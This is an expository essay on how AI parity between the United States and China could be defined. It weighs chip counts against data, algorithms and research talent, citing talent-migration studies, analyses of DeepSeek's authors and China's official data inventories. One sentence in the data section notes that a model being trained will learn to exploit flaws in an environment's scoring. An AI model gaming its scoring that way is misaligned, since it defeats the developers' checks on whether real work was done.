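# Researchers, data and know-how in definitions of AI parity between rival states

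## What a hardware count of AI parity includes and leaves out

Parity in artificial intelligence (AI) means a rough equality between two states in their capacity to build and run advanced AI systems. The idea comes from arms control, in which rivals have sometimes agreed to hold forces in a fixed proportion so that neither could gain much by attacking or cheating. Discussions of AI parity are nearly always about the United States and China. The two governments have no binding agreement on AI, and an essay from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that an enforceable one is probably out of reach for now. It recommends that each country reduce the risks at home, for its own reasons. Other writers have drafted terms for an agreement, and they tend to begin with hardware.

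*Compute* usually means the chips that train, test and run AI systems, and the calculations they perform. *Hardware parity* is equality measured by compute alone. This definition is attractive because inspectors can count chips, but it is open to doubt because a country needs more than chips to make AI.

### Why rivals would want a definition

A government that slows its AI industry runs the risk that its rival will not. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this risk with a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, the spread of methods from the leader. If the leader halts alone, the follower catches up after 12 months. If both halt, both gain, but each still has a reason to resume in secret, and the agreement holds only while each could detect a breach and respond in time. Gan takes the six-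 and 12-month figures from a scenario, not from data, so they illustrate a mechanism and do not measure the gap between the two countries.

Falling behind matters more if the leader's promises are unreliable. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) asks whether the United States could credibly promise not to use a decisive advantage from AI against its adversaries. It finds the prospects poor if adversaries are sure that the United States will gain and use such an advantage, and better if they are unsure. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) favours cooperation but concedes that no realistic commitment between states can change the payoffs once survival is at stake. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* notes that Japan left the Washington Naval Treaty system in 1934 and then built warships as it pleased, and that the Soviet Union secretly ran a vast weapons programme after signing the Biological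 Weapons Convention of 1972. It recommends talks between the American and Chinese governments but no signed agreement.

Parity partly eases the problem of trust, because a state that breaks an agreement while the two sides are level has no lead to exploit immediately. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts pervasive uncertainty about the balance of power and a fear of being overtaken, and an agreed definition of parity would give each side a number to compare. The idea has also reached chip design. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) lists "balance of power guarantees" among the uses of a proposed security processor that would let a chip's owner prove what the chip has done.

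However, a leading state that agreed to hardware parity would give up warning time. In Gan's model, a follower that has as much compute as the leader but is six months behind in capability catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

States could also reach an agreement without parity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in which the United States holds about 80% of the world's AI chips and China threatens war over a runaway American lead. The two settle on a mostly one-sided arrangement in which China checks that American development is moving slowly.

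### The inputs to AI, and why chips are the easy one

The standard list of inputs comes from *The AI triad and what it means for national security strategy* (Buchanan, 2020), which says that machine learning systems "use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." The triad is compute, algorithms and data. Algorithms are the procedures, written as code, that turn data into a working model, including the model's design and the recipe for training it. Data is the text, images and worked examples from which the model learns. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published the report, remarked that policymakers then gave enormous attention to algorithms and data but often overlooked chips.

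People produce the algorithms and much of the data, and they run the training. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) adds them to the triad of algorithms, data and compute as a "secondary input", which may understate their importance. A footnote cites the Transformer, the 2017 design behind modern language models, as an example of what human capital contributes, because its inventors worked with about as much data and compute as others already had.

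Sastry and colleagues mainly argue that compute has four properties that make it easier to govern than the other inputs. One is that it is detectable, because large clusters of chips fill buildings and draw a lot of power. Amazon's cloud division announced a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At 10.2 kilowatts for each eight-chip machine, it would draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling, storage and networking. A site that size would be hard to hide, though Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that an owner might put one underground, and that a satellite image of a data centre does not show whether the machines inside are running AI.

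Compute is also excludable. Whoever holds a chip can keep others off it by unplugging a cable, and two users cannot have the same processing time. States can exclude one another too. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* reports that under rules the Trump administration released in January 2026, Chinese customers could buy at most half as many of Nvidia's H200 chips as sellers place in the United States. A state cannot impose such a quota on a published method. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the encryption algorithm RSA.

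Hardware can be quantified because chips come in whole numbers and have rated speeds. For example, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) translates a ceiling of 5,000 trillion operations per second into five H100s or 16 of the older A100s.

A few companies control most of the supply of advanced AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes the large majority of the most advanced ones, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics chips when Sastry and colleagues wrote. China's Huawei does have its own AI chip, the 910C, but Nvidia's H200 has about 32% more processing power, according to AI Frontiers.

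Sastry and colleagues rate the inputs against each other as follows.

| Input | Easy to detect | Easy to withhold | Easy to quantify | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |

The ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and the authors admit that focusing on deep learning, which needs unusual amounts of compute, biases their analysis towards finding compute important. Still, the last row rates talent as easier to detect than data or algorithms but harder to quantify than either.

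### Hardware as a measure of national power

Some analysts use computing hardware, which can be counted, as the measure of a state's overall AI power. In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) present a qualitative model of how states compete through AI that assumes total computing speed determines a nation's AI power. They measure this speed in zettaFLOPS (10²¹ operations per second). To estimate current values, they take an open-source list of large data centres from the research group Epoch AI, convert each site's stock to an equivalent number of H100 chips, and multiply by four thousand trillion operations per second per chip. Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio has the equivalent of 475,704 H100s, or 1.90 zettaFLOPS. Alibaba's site at Zhangbei, the only Chinese site among the eleven they use, has the equivalent of 168,128, or 0.67 zettaFLOPS.

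Besides hardware, Clancy and Naugle propose counting a nation's frontier models, and they name skilled workers and data sets among the things needed to train new ones. But their own model treats workers as a limit on growth, not as a component of power, and the supplement offers only rough proxies for the number of workers. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) similarly infers power from chips. It likens AI systems to remote employees and argues that an economy's compute determines how many it can deploy. By this reasoning, the United States has ten times as many AI workers as China because it has roughly ten times the compute.

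Even chips need a counting rule. AI Frontiers puts the ratio of American to Chinese compute between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) cites a white paper from a Chinese state research academy that gives China 39% of the world's "intelligent computing" capacity and the United States 31%. The two ratios differ by a factor of more than ten. Growth between the estimates can hardly explain that gap, so the counters must disagree about which machines qualify or how many exist. Ratings for a single chip vary too. Clancy and Naugle credit an H100 with four times the speed implied by the ceiling in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, probably because a chip performs more operations per second on less precise numbers. Negotiators could settle such differences by writing the counting rule into the text of an agreement,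 though this would be tedious.

A harder problem is that whether two rivals are at parity depends on what is compared. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) assesses the AI industry layer by layer and rates the G7 countries and their partners dominant in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure, China ahead in energy, and the two sides at parity in AI models. By these ratings, the G7 countries and their partners would have a large lead if parity were defined by chips alone, but would be level with China if it were defined by models alone.

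The value of a chip also depends on when it is used and what for. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) point out in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* that better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for a given level of capability, so a fixed limit on compute allows more capable systems each year. Some powerful systems also need little compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took about a hundredth of the training compute of models like GPT-4.

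### Three things "uncountable" can mean

The common claim that data, algorithms and talent are uncountable combines three separate complaints, and a treaty would need a different remedy for each.

An input may be hidden from a rival. Satellites cannot photograph a training method that a company keeps secret, and a valuable data set can fit on disks in a cupboard. The owner may know exactly what it has, and inspection or intelligence might in principle give the rival access to that information.

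Some inputs are easy to observe but have no unit that tracks their value. Researchers publish, take jobs and cross borders, so outsiders can find many of them, but a head-count gives equal weight to a new doctoral student and to the person whose idea saves a laboratory a year of work. More inspectors would not solve this problem. Citation counts are meant to reflect these differences, but Sastry and colleagues note that they depend on the field and favour older researchers. The R Street Institute argues that AI as a whole lacks such a unit. It says there is "no equivalent of naval tonnage in the AI domain", because the number of a model's parameters, its adjustable internal values, is a poor guide to what the model can do. Sastry and colleagues would presumably answer that operations per second are such a unit. Operations per second measure hardware well, but it is disputed whether they also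 measure capacity.

A state may be able to count an input but not remove or cap it. A government could list every copy of a paper in its libraries, but it could not make readers forget the method. It could count the engineers in a laboratory and close the building, but they would keep their skills. Sastry and colleagues add that privacy and the freedoms of association and thought rightly restrict what governments may do about talent. A state has more options with chips, which it can seal, ship abroad or scrap.

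### Measuring, declaring and limiting

How good a count has to be depends on its use. *Measuring* an input means estimating how much of it a state has. A rival's analysts can do this without permission, as the work with Epoch AI's open-source list shows, and a rough index may be good enough. *Declaring* an input means formally telling treaty partners what one has. The partners will then want *verification*, a way to become justifiably confident that the declaration is true. *Limiting* an input means accepting a ceiling or a ban and keeping to it.

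Declaring AI hardware, unlike measuring it, can endanger the country that declares it. Gan cites the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to assure one side of compliance can endanger the other. A complete declaration of a country's AI sites would give an attacker a list of targets. Clancy and Naugle report that Iran deliberately targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026.

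A unit of measurement has to meet a higher standard when an agreement uses it to set limits, because each party will build up to whatever the text permits and favour whatever it fails to count. But some limits don't require a count, since a government can forbid a type of experiment without knowing how many researchers it employs. Two proposals count chips and also cover research by other means. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) caps the number of operations used in training, which inspectors would verify by tracking chips, and prohibits dangerous research, with separate verification. The other is Plan A, the US–China deal proposed in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. As Gan summarises it, each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and both sides make their research transparent.

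### The argument against hardware parity

The case against a definition that counts only hardware has three premises.

1. Two states with equal hardware can differ in AI capacity, because data, algorithms and people also affect it.
2. The United States and China do differ in those other inputs.
3. Nobody can count the other inputs.

Therefore hardware parity is not parity.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* offers some evidence for the first premise, finding that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. If that is right, one of two states under the same cap could still gain a lead through better methods. The size of that lead would depend partly on whether researchers and chips can substitute for each other. The second premise requires one state to have a net advantage, since better data in one and better engineers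 in the other might roughly cancel out.

Given such a net difference, the first two premises are enough to show that equal hardware would leave the rivals unequal. The third is that negotiators could not repair the definition by adding what it omits, and its strength depends on what "uncountable" means. If the missing inputs are merely hidden, the remedy is inspection. If they lack a unit, a state could still declare facts about them, such as the names of its laboratories, but nobody could say when the totals were equal. If nobody can take them away, the parties could know of an inequality but be unable to remove it, except perhaps by giving the weaker side more chips.

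## Counting research talent and its migration

A state's *talent pool* is the set of people available to it at a given time who can advance AI research or engineering. Sastry and colleagues rated talent as the hardest input to quantify, but MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) calls it "one of the most clearly quantifiable inputs" to AI. MacroPolo, a think tank of the Paulson Institute, counted researchers, whose names, degrees and employers an analyst can look up, and did not assess what each can do. Even counting them is less simple than MacroPolo suggests, because the analyst has to decide which country each researcher belongs to.

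### Rules for assigning a researcher to a state

An analyst could assign researchers to countries by birthplace, first degree, current workplace or the employer's home country. Professional profiles rarely list birthplace, so studies of AI talent usually use the country of the first degree as a proxy. This misclassifies some people. Someone who left Shanghai at 18 to study at Stanford counts as American, and someone with a first degree from Beijing still counts as Chinese after twenty years of American citizenship.

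Place of work is ambiguous too. MacroPolo's *America's Got AI Talent* (2020) uses the employer's headquarters in one chart and the researcher's physical location in another. A researcher at an American company's laboratory in Beijing counts as American by headquarters and Chinese by location. The two rules give similar totals. Among authors with Chinese first degrees at a leading conference in 2019, MacroPolo found 34% living in China, and Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, found 37% at Chinese institutions. The rules may classify more individuals differently than these totals suggest, because differences in opposite directions cancel out.

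The choice of rule matters most for people who studied in one of the rival countries and work in the other. Sheehan and Zhuang of the Carnegie Endowment found 100 such people in a sample of 675 authors from the 2019 conference, all with first degrees from China and all working or studying at American institutions that year. Counting these 100 by first degree instead of workplace lowers the United States' share of the whole sample from 59% to 44% and raises China's from 11% to 26%. The American lead shrinks from more than five to one to 1.7 to one.

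One well-known case is Yang Zhilin, who earned his first degree at Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2015 and then a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, where he was lead author on several widely cited papers. According to Sheehan and Zhuang, he returned to China in 2023 to found Moonshot AI, which has since raised more than a billion dollars and released the Kimi series of models. If researchers are classified by first degree, Yang has always counted as Chinese, while by last degree he still counts as American. Classifying him by workplace, which changes his status from American to Chinese in 2023, best fits the idea of a pool of talent that a state can draw on. But the United States still gets some benefit from his work, because Moonshot publishes its models for anyone to use and many American start-ups now build on them.

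Governments sometimes count degrees awarded instead of people working in AI. The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) finds that China awards more AI-relevant bachelor's degrees and doctorates than the United States, and that its numbers are growing faster. It adds that the United States "still produces a larger share of top AI researchers". MacroPolo had found that 47% of top researchers in 2022 had first degrees from China, and the news site OODA Loop gives the American share in the same study as about 18%. Both claims could be true if the White House credits the country that awarded the doctorate. Even so, nearly half of the people who earn AI-relevant doctorates in the United States are not American citizens, and some of them will leave.

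Negotiators would also have a motive to fight over the counting rule. If an agreement capped the number of researchers, or gave extra chips to the side with fewer researchers, each state would benefit from a lower count. The United States would then argue for counting researchers by where they earned their first degree, which gave it 18% of top researchers in 2022, and China would argue for counting them by where they work, which gave it 28%. Each would presumably prefer the other rule in a speech about national strength.

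### How the Talent Tracker samples researchers

The Global AI Talent Tracker takes its sample from the authors of papers at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the most selective meetings in the field. For each author it records where the person took a first degree, went to graduate school and now works. NeurIPS accepted 21.6% of the papers submitted in 2019 and 25.6% in 2022, and MacroPolo accordingly describes the authors as roughly the top 20% of AI researchers. MacroPolo, OODA Loop and Sheehan and Zhuang report these shares:

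| Share of sampled authors | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 29% | 47% |
| First degree from the United States | 20% | 18% |
| Working at a Chinese institution | 11% | 28% |
| Working at an American institution | 59% | 42% |

Counted by where researchers earned their first degree, China led in both years and widened its lead. Counted by where they worked, the United States led in both years, but its advantage fell from more than five to one to 1.5 to one. Among a more select group, roughly the top 2% of researchers, MacroPolo found that the United States was still far ahead as a place to work in 2022.

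NeurIPS accepted 1,428 papers in 2019 and 2,671 in 2022. If the number of authors per paper stayed the same, the number of authors at American institutions grew by about a third, even though their share fell by 17 percentage points, and the number at Chinese institutions grew nearly fivefold. Parity depends on the ratio between the two countries, but these figures do not show an exodus from the United States.

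The label "top 20%" comes from the acceptance rate for papers, not from a ranking of people. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* reports that NeurIPS accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions in 2025. That rate is close to the one in 2022, but the number of accepted papers is 3.7 times that of 2019. Probably there are many more excellent researchers than six years ago and the bar has also dropped, but the tracker cannot separate the two effects.

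The counts are also subject to sampling error. If the 675 authors were a simple random sample, each of the 2019 shares would be accurate to within about four percentage points. An earlier study by MacroPolo (2019) gave a margin of about 10% for its estimate that 2,788 NeurIPS authors had studied in China. Errors of this size hardly matter when the shares are 59% and 11%, but they would matter a good deal to a treaty that required the two pools to be equal, because one side could be a tenth larger without the difference showing in the count.

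Researchers' workplaces, at least, can be counted without sampling. AI World, a group affiliated with a European think tank, went through every paper that NeurIPS accepted in 2025 and recorded the authors' institutions. Tsinghua came first and Google second, followed by Peking University and the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences. A full count removes sampling error, but it still depends on a rule for assigning people to states and on the assumption that the researchers who matter publish at NeurIPS.

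### Keeping researchers and attracting new ones

The *stock* of a talent pool is the number of people in it on a given date. The *flow* of migration is the number who arrive minus the number who leave over a given period. The evidence on the American pool looks contradictory if the two are confused.

There were good reasons to expect the number of Chinese researchers in the United States to fall after 2018. Sheehan and Zhuang list long visa delays, talk of banning Chinese students altogether, and indictments of Chinese researchers, many of which did not hold up under further investigation. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identify as Chinese, 42% said they felt racially profiled by the US government. Chinese companies had also begun to offer frontier work, which had been scarce in China five or ten years earlier.

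Sheehan and Zhuang checked where the 100 researchers were six years later. Eighty-seven were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries. Of the 87, 41 worked for American companies, 40 were professors, and six were finishing doctorates or in postdoctoral posts. About as many would have been expected to stay without the tensions, since historically around 90% of Chinese students who earned doctorates in the United States remained there long term.

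With a sample of only a hundred people, the true share of their generation who left for China could plausibly be between 6% and 17%, if the sample is typical. The ten who left were also unusually accomplished. Two founded companies, two took leading roles at large technology firms, and five became professors at top Chinese universities.

These 100 people had settled in the United States before 2020, so their choices are weak evidence of where students in Beijing now go to graduate school. Sheehan and Zhuang suspect that more such students stay in China, but they note that the 2022 tracker does not give the share who did. The share who work at American institutions can be roughly estimated from published figures. KrASIA reports that 38% of top researchers at American institutions in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities. American institutions had 42% of all top researchers, so about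 16% of the total were Chinese graduates working in the United States. Chinese graduates made up 47% of the total, so about a third of them were at American institutions, down from 56% in 2019.

Researchers at American institutions who had graduated from Chinese universities were about 16% of all NeurIPS authors in both 2019 and 2022. Because the conference nearly doubled in size between those years, the United States had more of these researchers in 2022, but they were a much smaller share of those China's universities had produced.

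This pattern had strengthened by 2025. *The Economist* published an analysis of NeurIPS 2025 authors in March 2026, and City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports its main figures. Half of the presenting researchers had begun their careers in China. Nearly 70% of those with a Chinese first degree had stayed there, more than double the share in 2019. Nine of the ten universities that had awarded the most first degrees to these researchers were Chinese. About 37% of top researchers now worked in China. The American share was 42% in 2022, and if it has kept falling, the two countries may now employ nearly equal shares of top researchers.

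China has built its pool of researchers almost entirely from its own universities and attracts few foreigners. Half the authors studied in China, and 70% of those work there. They make up 35% of all authors, which is nearly all of the 37% who work in China. In the United States, scientists with first degrees from other countries produced two-thirds of the top-tier papers in 2019, according to MacroPolo. An American government can therefore damage its own pool more than a Chinese government can by closing the border. Chinese controls on researchers' travel may now keep some people at home who would otherwise have left.

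China looks even stronger by looser standards. City AM, citing the research-data company Digital Science, reports that China has more active AI researchers than the United States, Britain and Europe combined. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reports that corresponding authors based in China accounted for 40% of the 40,000 articles that the Association for Computing Machinery, a large computing society, published in the previous year, double the share in 2020. Negotiators would thus need to agree on who counts as a researcher and which country each one counts toward.

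Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index, measures migration directly, using data from Zeki, which identifies AI authors and inventors by their papers, data sets and models. The net flow into the United States fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. The chart plots a 12-month rolling average, so these are probably people per month, which would put the net gain at about 3,900 in the peak year and about 310 in 2025. The United States had 220,520 AI authors and inventors in total. The fall in migration has so far barely changed that number, because even the peak yearly gain was less than 2% of it.

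Some of the chapter's headlines are easy to misread. According to one, the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has dropped by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year. However, the chart beneath it shows arrivals minus departures, so some of the drop could come from more people leaving. According to another, the United States has more AI talent than any other country, but Zeki's data leave out talent in China, the one rival that matters for a parity agreement.

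For such an agreement, the stock of researchers shows roughly where the two sides stand when they sign, and the flow shows which way the balance is shifting. The shift could be slow, but a government could also change the stock abruptly. MacroPolo used its 2019 data to estimate what would happen if the United States revoked the visas and immigration status of every top-tier researcher from China and all of them went home. The United States would lose 29% of its top-tier researchers, China would more than double its own, and the gap between the countries would shrink by two-thirds. A single decree probably could not transfer the same share of America's chips to China.

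### The authors of DeepSeek's papers

Conference samples describe national talent pools, but researchers can also start from a successful company and trace where its people came from. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, did this for DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model alarmed American investors in January 2025. They used OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, to reconstruct where the 223 authors listed on its first five papers had studied and worked. Their update, published in June 2026 (Hoover Institution, 2026), adds the papers on DeepSeek's V3.2 and V4 models.

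| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Affiliated only with Chinese institutions | 111 (55.2%) | 145 (53.5%) |
| Ever affiliated with a US institution | 49 | 80 |

In the first study, 31 of the 49 authors with American ties had spent only a year in the United States. Nine had stayed five years or more, and only three of those still had an American affiliation. By the update, 70.3% of the authors who had moved between countries had ended up in China, and how long researchers stayed in the United States did not predict whether they would return.

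Zegart and Johnston concluded in 2025 that the United States could not assume a permanent lead in talent, and that export controls and spending on computing would not solve the problem. In their update, they divide the problem into retention, as American institutions train researchers who then leave, and independence, as China now produces frontier researchers who never study or work in the United States.

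The evidence for the retention problem is weak. Everyone in the sample wrote papers for a company in China, so a Chinese student who took a doctorate at Stanford and then joined Google had almost no chance of being included. The sample would therefore show a high rate of return even if very few people returned. Measuring retention requires starting with researchers in the United States and checking where they are later. Sheehan and Zhuang did this over six years and found that 10% had gone to China. Their figure doesn't conflict with Hoover's 70.3%, because the two measure different things.

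The evidence for independence is better. A single case is enough to show that a country can staff a frontier laboratory mostly with people it trained itself, and DeepSeek appears to be such a case. If so, the United States could not withhold research talent from China as it can withhold chips, even by closing its universities to Chinese students.

The exact percentages are less reliable, because OpenAlex has to work out which publications belong to which person, and many Chinese researchers share a name. The American institutions that the first study links to DeepSeek authors include Boston Children's Hospital, a cancer centre in Texas, the drug companies Pfizer and Amgen, and a maker of fuel cells. Many of these entries are probably cases of mistaken identity, though a few of DeepSeek's staff may have had unusual careers. Such mistakes would mostly add foreign affiliations to people who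 never left China, so the true share with purely Chinese careers could be higher than the studies found.

The estimate is also uncertain because the update has no affiliation for 85 of its 356 authors (24%), compared with 10% in the first study. The share who had spent their careers in China could therefore be anywhere from 41%, if none of the 85 had, to 65%, if all had. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* (2026) describes DeepSeek's team as "entirely educated in China", a much stronger claim than either study supports.

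### What author lists leave out

All these counts treat authorship as a sign of ability to advance AI. That was more reasonable when the best systems came out of universities. In 2025 companies produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models that Stanford HAI lists, and universities produced one on their own. Yet nearly half of the 87 researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang found still in the United States were professors. A NeurIPS sample gives university researchers far more weight than their part in building frontier models justifies.

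Companies have also become more secretive. Developers released 80 of the 95 models without their training code, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size or training data of several of their largest. A company can withhold these details and still publish many papers, as Google did when it ranked second at NeurIPS 2025. But researchers cannot submit their best results to a conference if those results are trade secrets. If American laboratories keep more secret than Chinese ones, as the open release of models like DeepSeek's and Moonshot's suggests, NeurIPS counts will understate the American talent pool by an amount nobody has measured.

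MacroPolo's *The Talent* faulted most attempts to map AI researchers for showing only a single moment and ignoring differences in skill. Repeating the tracker shows changes over time. The tracker accounts for skill more crudely, by setting a threshold and counting everyone above it equally.

Researchers above that bar could differ very widely. Zegart and Johnston compared DeepSeek's authors with the 265 people listed on the document OpenAI published with its o1 model. The OpenAI authors had an average of 4,403 citations each but a median of only 338, so a few heavily cited researchers account for most of the total. DeepSeek's average was 1,059 and its median 249. OpenAI's team looks about four times as strong as DeepSeek's by the average, but only about a third stronger by the median. DeepSeek's R1 paper lists 18 of its 194 contributors as "core contributors", which also suggests that a small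 group matters most.

Weighting researchers by their citations would not solve this. The median citation count for DeepSeek's authors rose from 249 to 681 between the two Hoover studies, which the Hoover Institution attributes partly to the attention that DeepSeek's 2025 papers received. Citation counts thus rise after a breakthrough, but a rival would want to identify the researchers who are about to make one.

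Engineers are the largest omission. Training a frontier model takes people who keep thousands of chips working together, clean the data and find out why a run has failed, and they may never write a conference paper. DeepSeek's technical reports credit such people. The V3 paper lists 148 authors under research and engineering, 30 under data annotation and 17 under business and compliance, with two more in mixed roles. But a list this broad makes the Hoover studies count even a compliance officer as DeepSeek talent. The same researcher could be one of 18 people or one of 197, depending on which of the company's papers an analyst uses. Neither number measures how many people the company could lose before its work slowed.

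Finally, the counts work only while researchers from both countries keep publishing in the same places. Joint papers by Chinese and American researchers have become a smaller share of the total in recent years, according to The Wire China. It also quotes a member of the organising committee of NeurIPS 2026, who wrote on a Chinese social network, "We cannot always tie our destiny to rules formulated by others." If Chinese scientists moved to their own conferences, China's share at NeurIPS would drop even if nobody had changed jobs. An agreement that used such a count would give a state that wanted to look weaker a reason to tell its best researchers to stop submitting papers.

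## Proprietary data and why bytes do not measure it

*Proprietary data* is data that is useful for building AI and that its holder does not publish. Developers hold several kinds, and for nearly all of them the number of bytes is a poor guide to value. Data might look easier to write into a parity agreement than researchers because it comes in bytes and China's government regularly publishes totals, whereas a head-count does not measure researchers' ability.

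### The kinds of data developers hold

A developer first trains a language model to predict text from an enormous collection, which gives the model general knowledge. The developer then trains the model on much smaller, more carefully chosen datasets to follow instructions, reason and use tools. This work uses five kinds of data.

| Kind | What it contributes | How a rival could get it |
|---|---|---|
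| Collected text and media | General knowledge and command of language | Collect the public part again and license the rest |
| User interactions | Evidence of what people want and where the model fails | Attract similar users, or obtain leaked logs |
| Expert-written examples | Worked solutions in fields such as medicine and programming | Hire experts to write new ones |
| Training environments | Practice at tasks that a program can score | Build or buy them, or copy the files |
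| Machine-generated data | Practice material made to order | Generate it with a model of similar ability |

A training environment gives a model a task, such as repairing software, and scores the attempt automatically, for example by running the software's tests. The model learns by trial and error, and every run yields new training data. The environment's files can be small and easy to copy, but writing them takes skill because a model will learn to exploit any flaw in the scoring.

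Text collected from the web gives its holder the least protection against rivals, who can collect the same text. Often only the filtering is proprietary. User interactions are probably the hardest kind of data to replace, because a developer needs customers to produce them.

A count of chips already captures some of this, because machine-generated data and a model's practice in environments both take computing power. A state under a hardware cap would have to use part of its allowance on them, but not on expert-written examples or logs from its customers.

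### Why volume is a poor unit

A dataset is worth whatever improvement it brings. Suppose that a model M scores P(M) on the tasks its developer cares about, and P(M + D) after further training on a dataset D. The value of D is then:

P(M + D) − P(M)

The formula does not include the size of D, and the value depends on the model and the tasks as much as on the data. An archive of factory video may be worth a lot to a company that makes robots and nothing to one that wants a model to prove theorems. A set of school mathematics problems can improve a model that gets half of them right, but not one that already solves them all.

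The values of datasets also do not add up as bytes do. A second copy of an archive doubles the space required but adds almost no value. This matters for a treaty because parity requires a total for each side. Negotiators can add up the operations per second of all a state's data centres, but even if they knew the value of each of its datasets, they could not add up those values, because the datasets overlap.

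A dataset can even become more valuable as it shrinks, since a developer that deletes the worst third of its text may get a better model. Measuring data in bytes also gives video more weight than text. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, the word fragments in which language models process text. At roughly four bytes a token, that is only 60 terabytes.

### China's official inventories

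China has gone further than most countries in counting its data. Beijing designated data a factor of production in 2020 and treats it as a source of national power, according to *The People's Republic of Data* (2026), a brief from the USCC, the commission that advises the US Congress on economic and security relations with China. China's National Data Administration surveys the country's data every year. China produced 52.26 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes) in 2025, 27% more than the year before (Tang, 2026, *China's data production hits 52.26 zettabytes in 2025*). That was 27.44% of the world total, according to CGTN's *China's data output reaches 52.26 zettabytes in 2025* (2026).

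Very little of this data is useful for training AI, and most of it is not kept. 人民網日本語版's *中国2025年のデータ生成総量、世界の約27％を占める* (2026), an article from the Japanese edition of the People's Daily website, puts the data stored in China at 2.53 zettabytes, less than 5% of what the country produced in 2025. Training and running AI systems used 199.48 exabytes, about 0.4% of the year's output, and slightly more than half of that was used to run them. The datasets that the administration classes as high-quality held 908 petabytes, roughly one byte for every 58,000 produced.

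The administration has since updated its figures for high-quality datasets. Xinhua's *China builds around 120,000 high-quality datasets* (2026) gives the June figures, and GDN Online (2026) gives the August figures. Dividing the total size by the number of datasets gives the average size for each month.

| Date | High-quality datasets | Total volume (petabytes) | Average size (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
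| End of 2025 | 110,000 | 908 | 8 |
| End of June 2026 | 120,000 | 1,565 | 13 |
| August 2026 | 126,000 | 1,815 | 14 |

In about eight months, China's stock of datasets doubled in volume and grew by 15% in number, so a treaty could record either a surge or modest growth, depending on which measure it used. The datasets may have become richer, or they may just contain more video. The August total is about 30,000 times the volume of text used to train Llama 3, so most of it is presumably images, video and readings from machines and instruments.

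The official definition of a high-quality dataset is hard to apply. The finance site 金融界's *国家数据局：全国已建成高质量数据集超12.6万个，总体量超1815PB* (2026) defines one as processed data that developers can use directly to train AI models and that effectively improves the models' performance. Whether a dataset meets the last condition depends on the model and the task, and the definition specifies neither. Outsiders can also check few of the datasets, because the national system that lists them had published just over 1,700 since April, or about 1.3% of the total.

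China is trying to measure data in money. USCC describes government-led exchanges where companies trade data, along with new accounting rules for it. But price is also an imperfect measure, because it depends on what the buyer already has, and developers are unlikely to offer their most valuable data for sale. National totals in yuan are even rougher measures. GDN Online values China's data industry at 6.78 trillion yuan (about $1 trillion) in 2025, but that figure includes AI application software and services that sell tokens, so it counts products of AI along with inputs to it.

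A count of workers would at least measure effort. Global Times' *China builds around 120,000 high-quality datasets* reports that seven pilot cities employ about 140,000 data annotators, who label or describe data for training. But like a headcount of researchers, this figure does not reflect differences in skill.

### Does population size give China an advantage?

In his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*, Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who once headed Google's business in China, popularised the idea that the country's vast number of internet users gives it an edge in AI. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so if useful data grew in proportion to population, China would lead by four to one.

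The official survey is evidence against such a simple link. Software and AI systems generated 26.92 of the 52.26 zettabytes, more than half, and overtook connected devices as the largest source. Companies produced about nine-tenths of the increase over 2024, with manufacturing and transport and logistics adding the most. The size of a country's industry probably explains these figures better than its population does.

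American companies also have users all over the world, so the population of the United States is the wrong figure to compare with China's. A hundred million similar requests may also teach a model little more than one million would. The claim that China's larger population gives it a data advantage was more plausible for the AI of 2018, which recommended products and recognised faces, than it is for models that write software, because the supply of experts and environments those models learn from does not grow in proportion to population.

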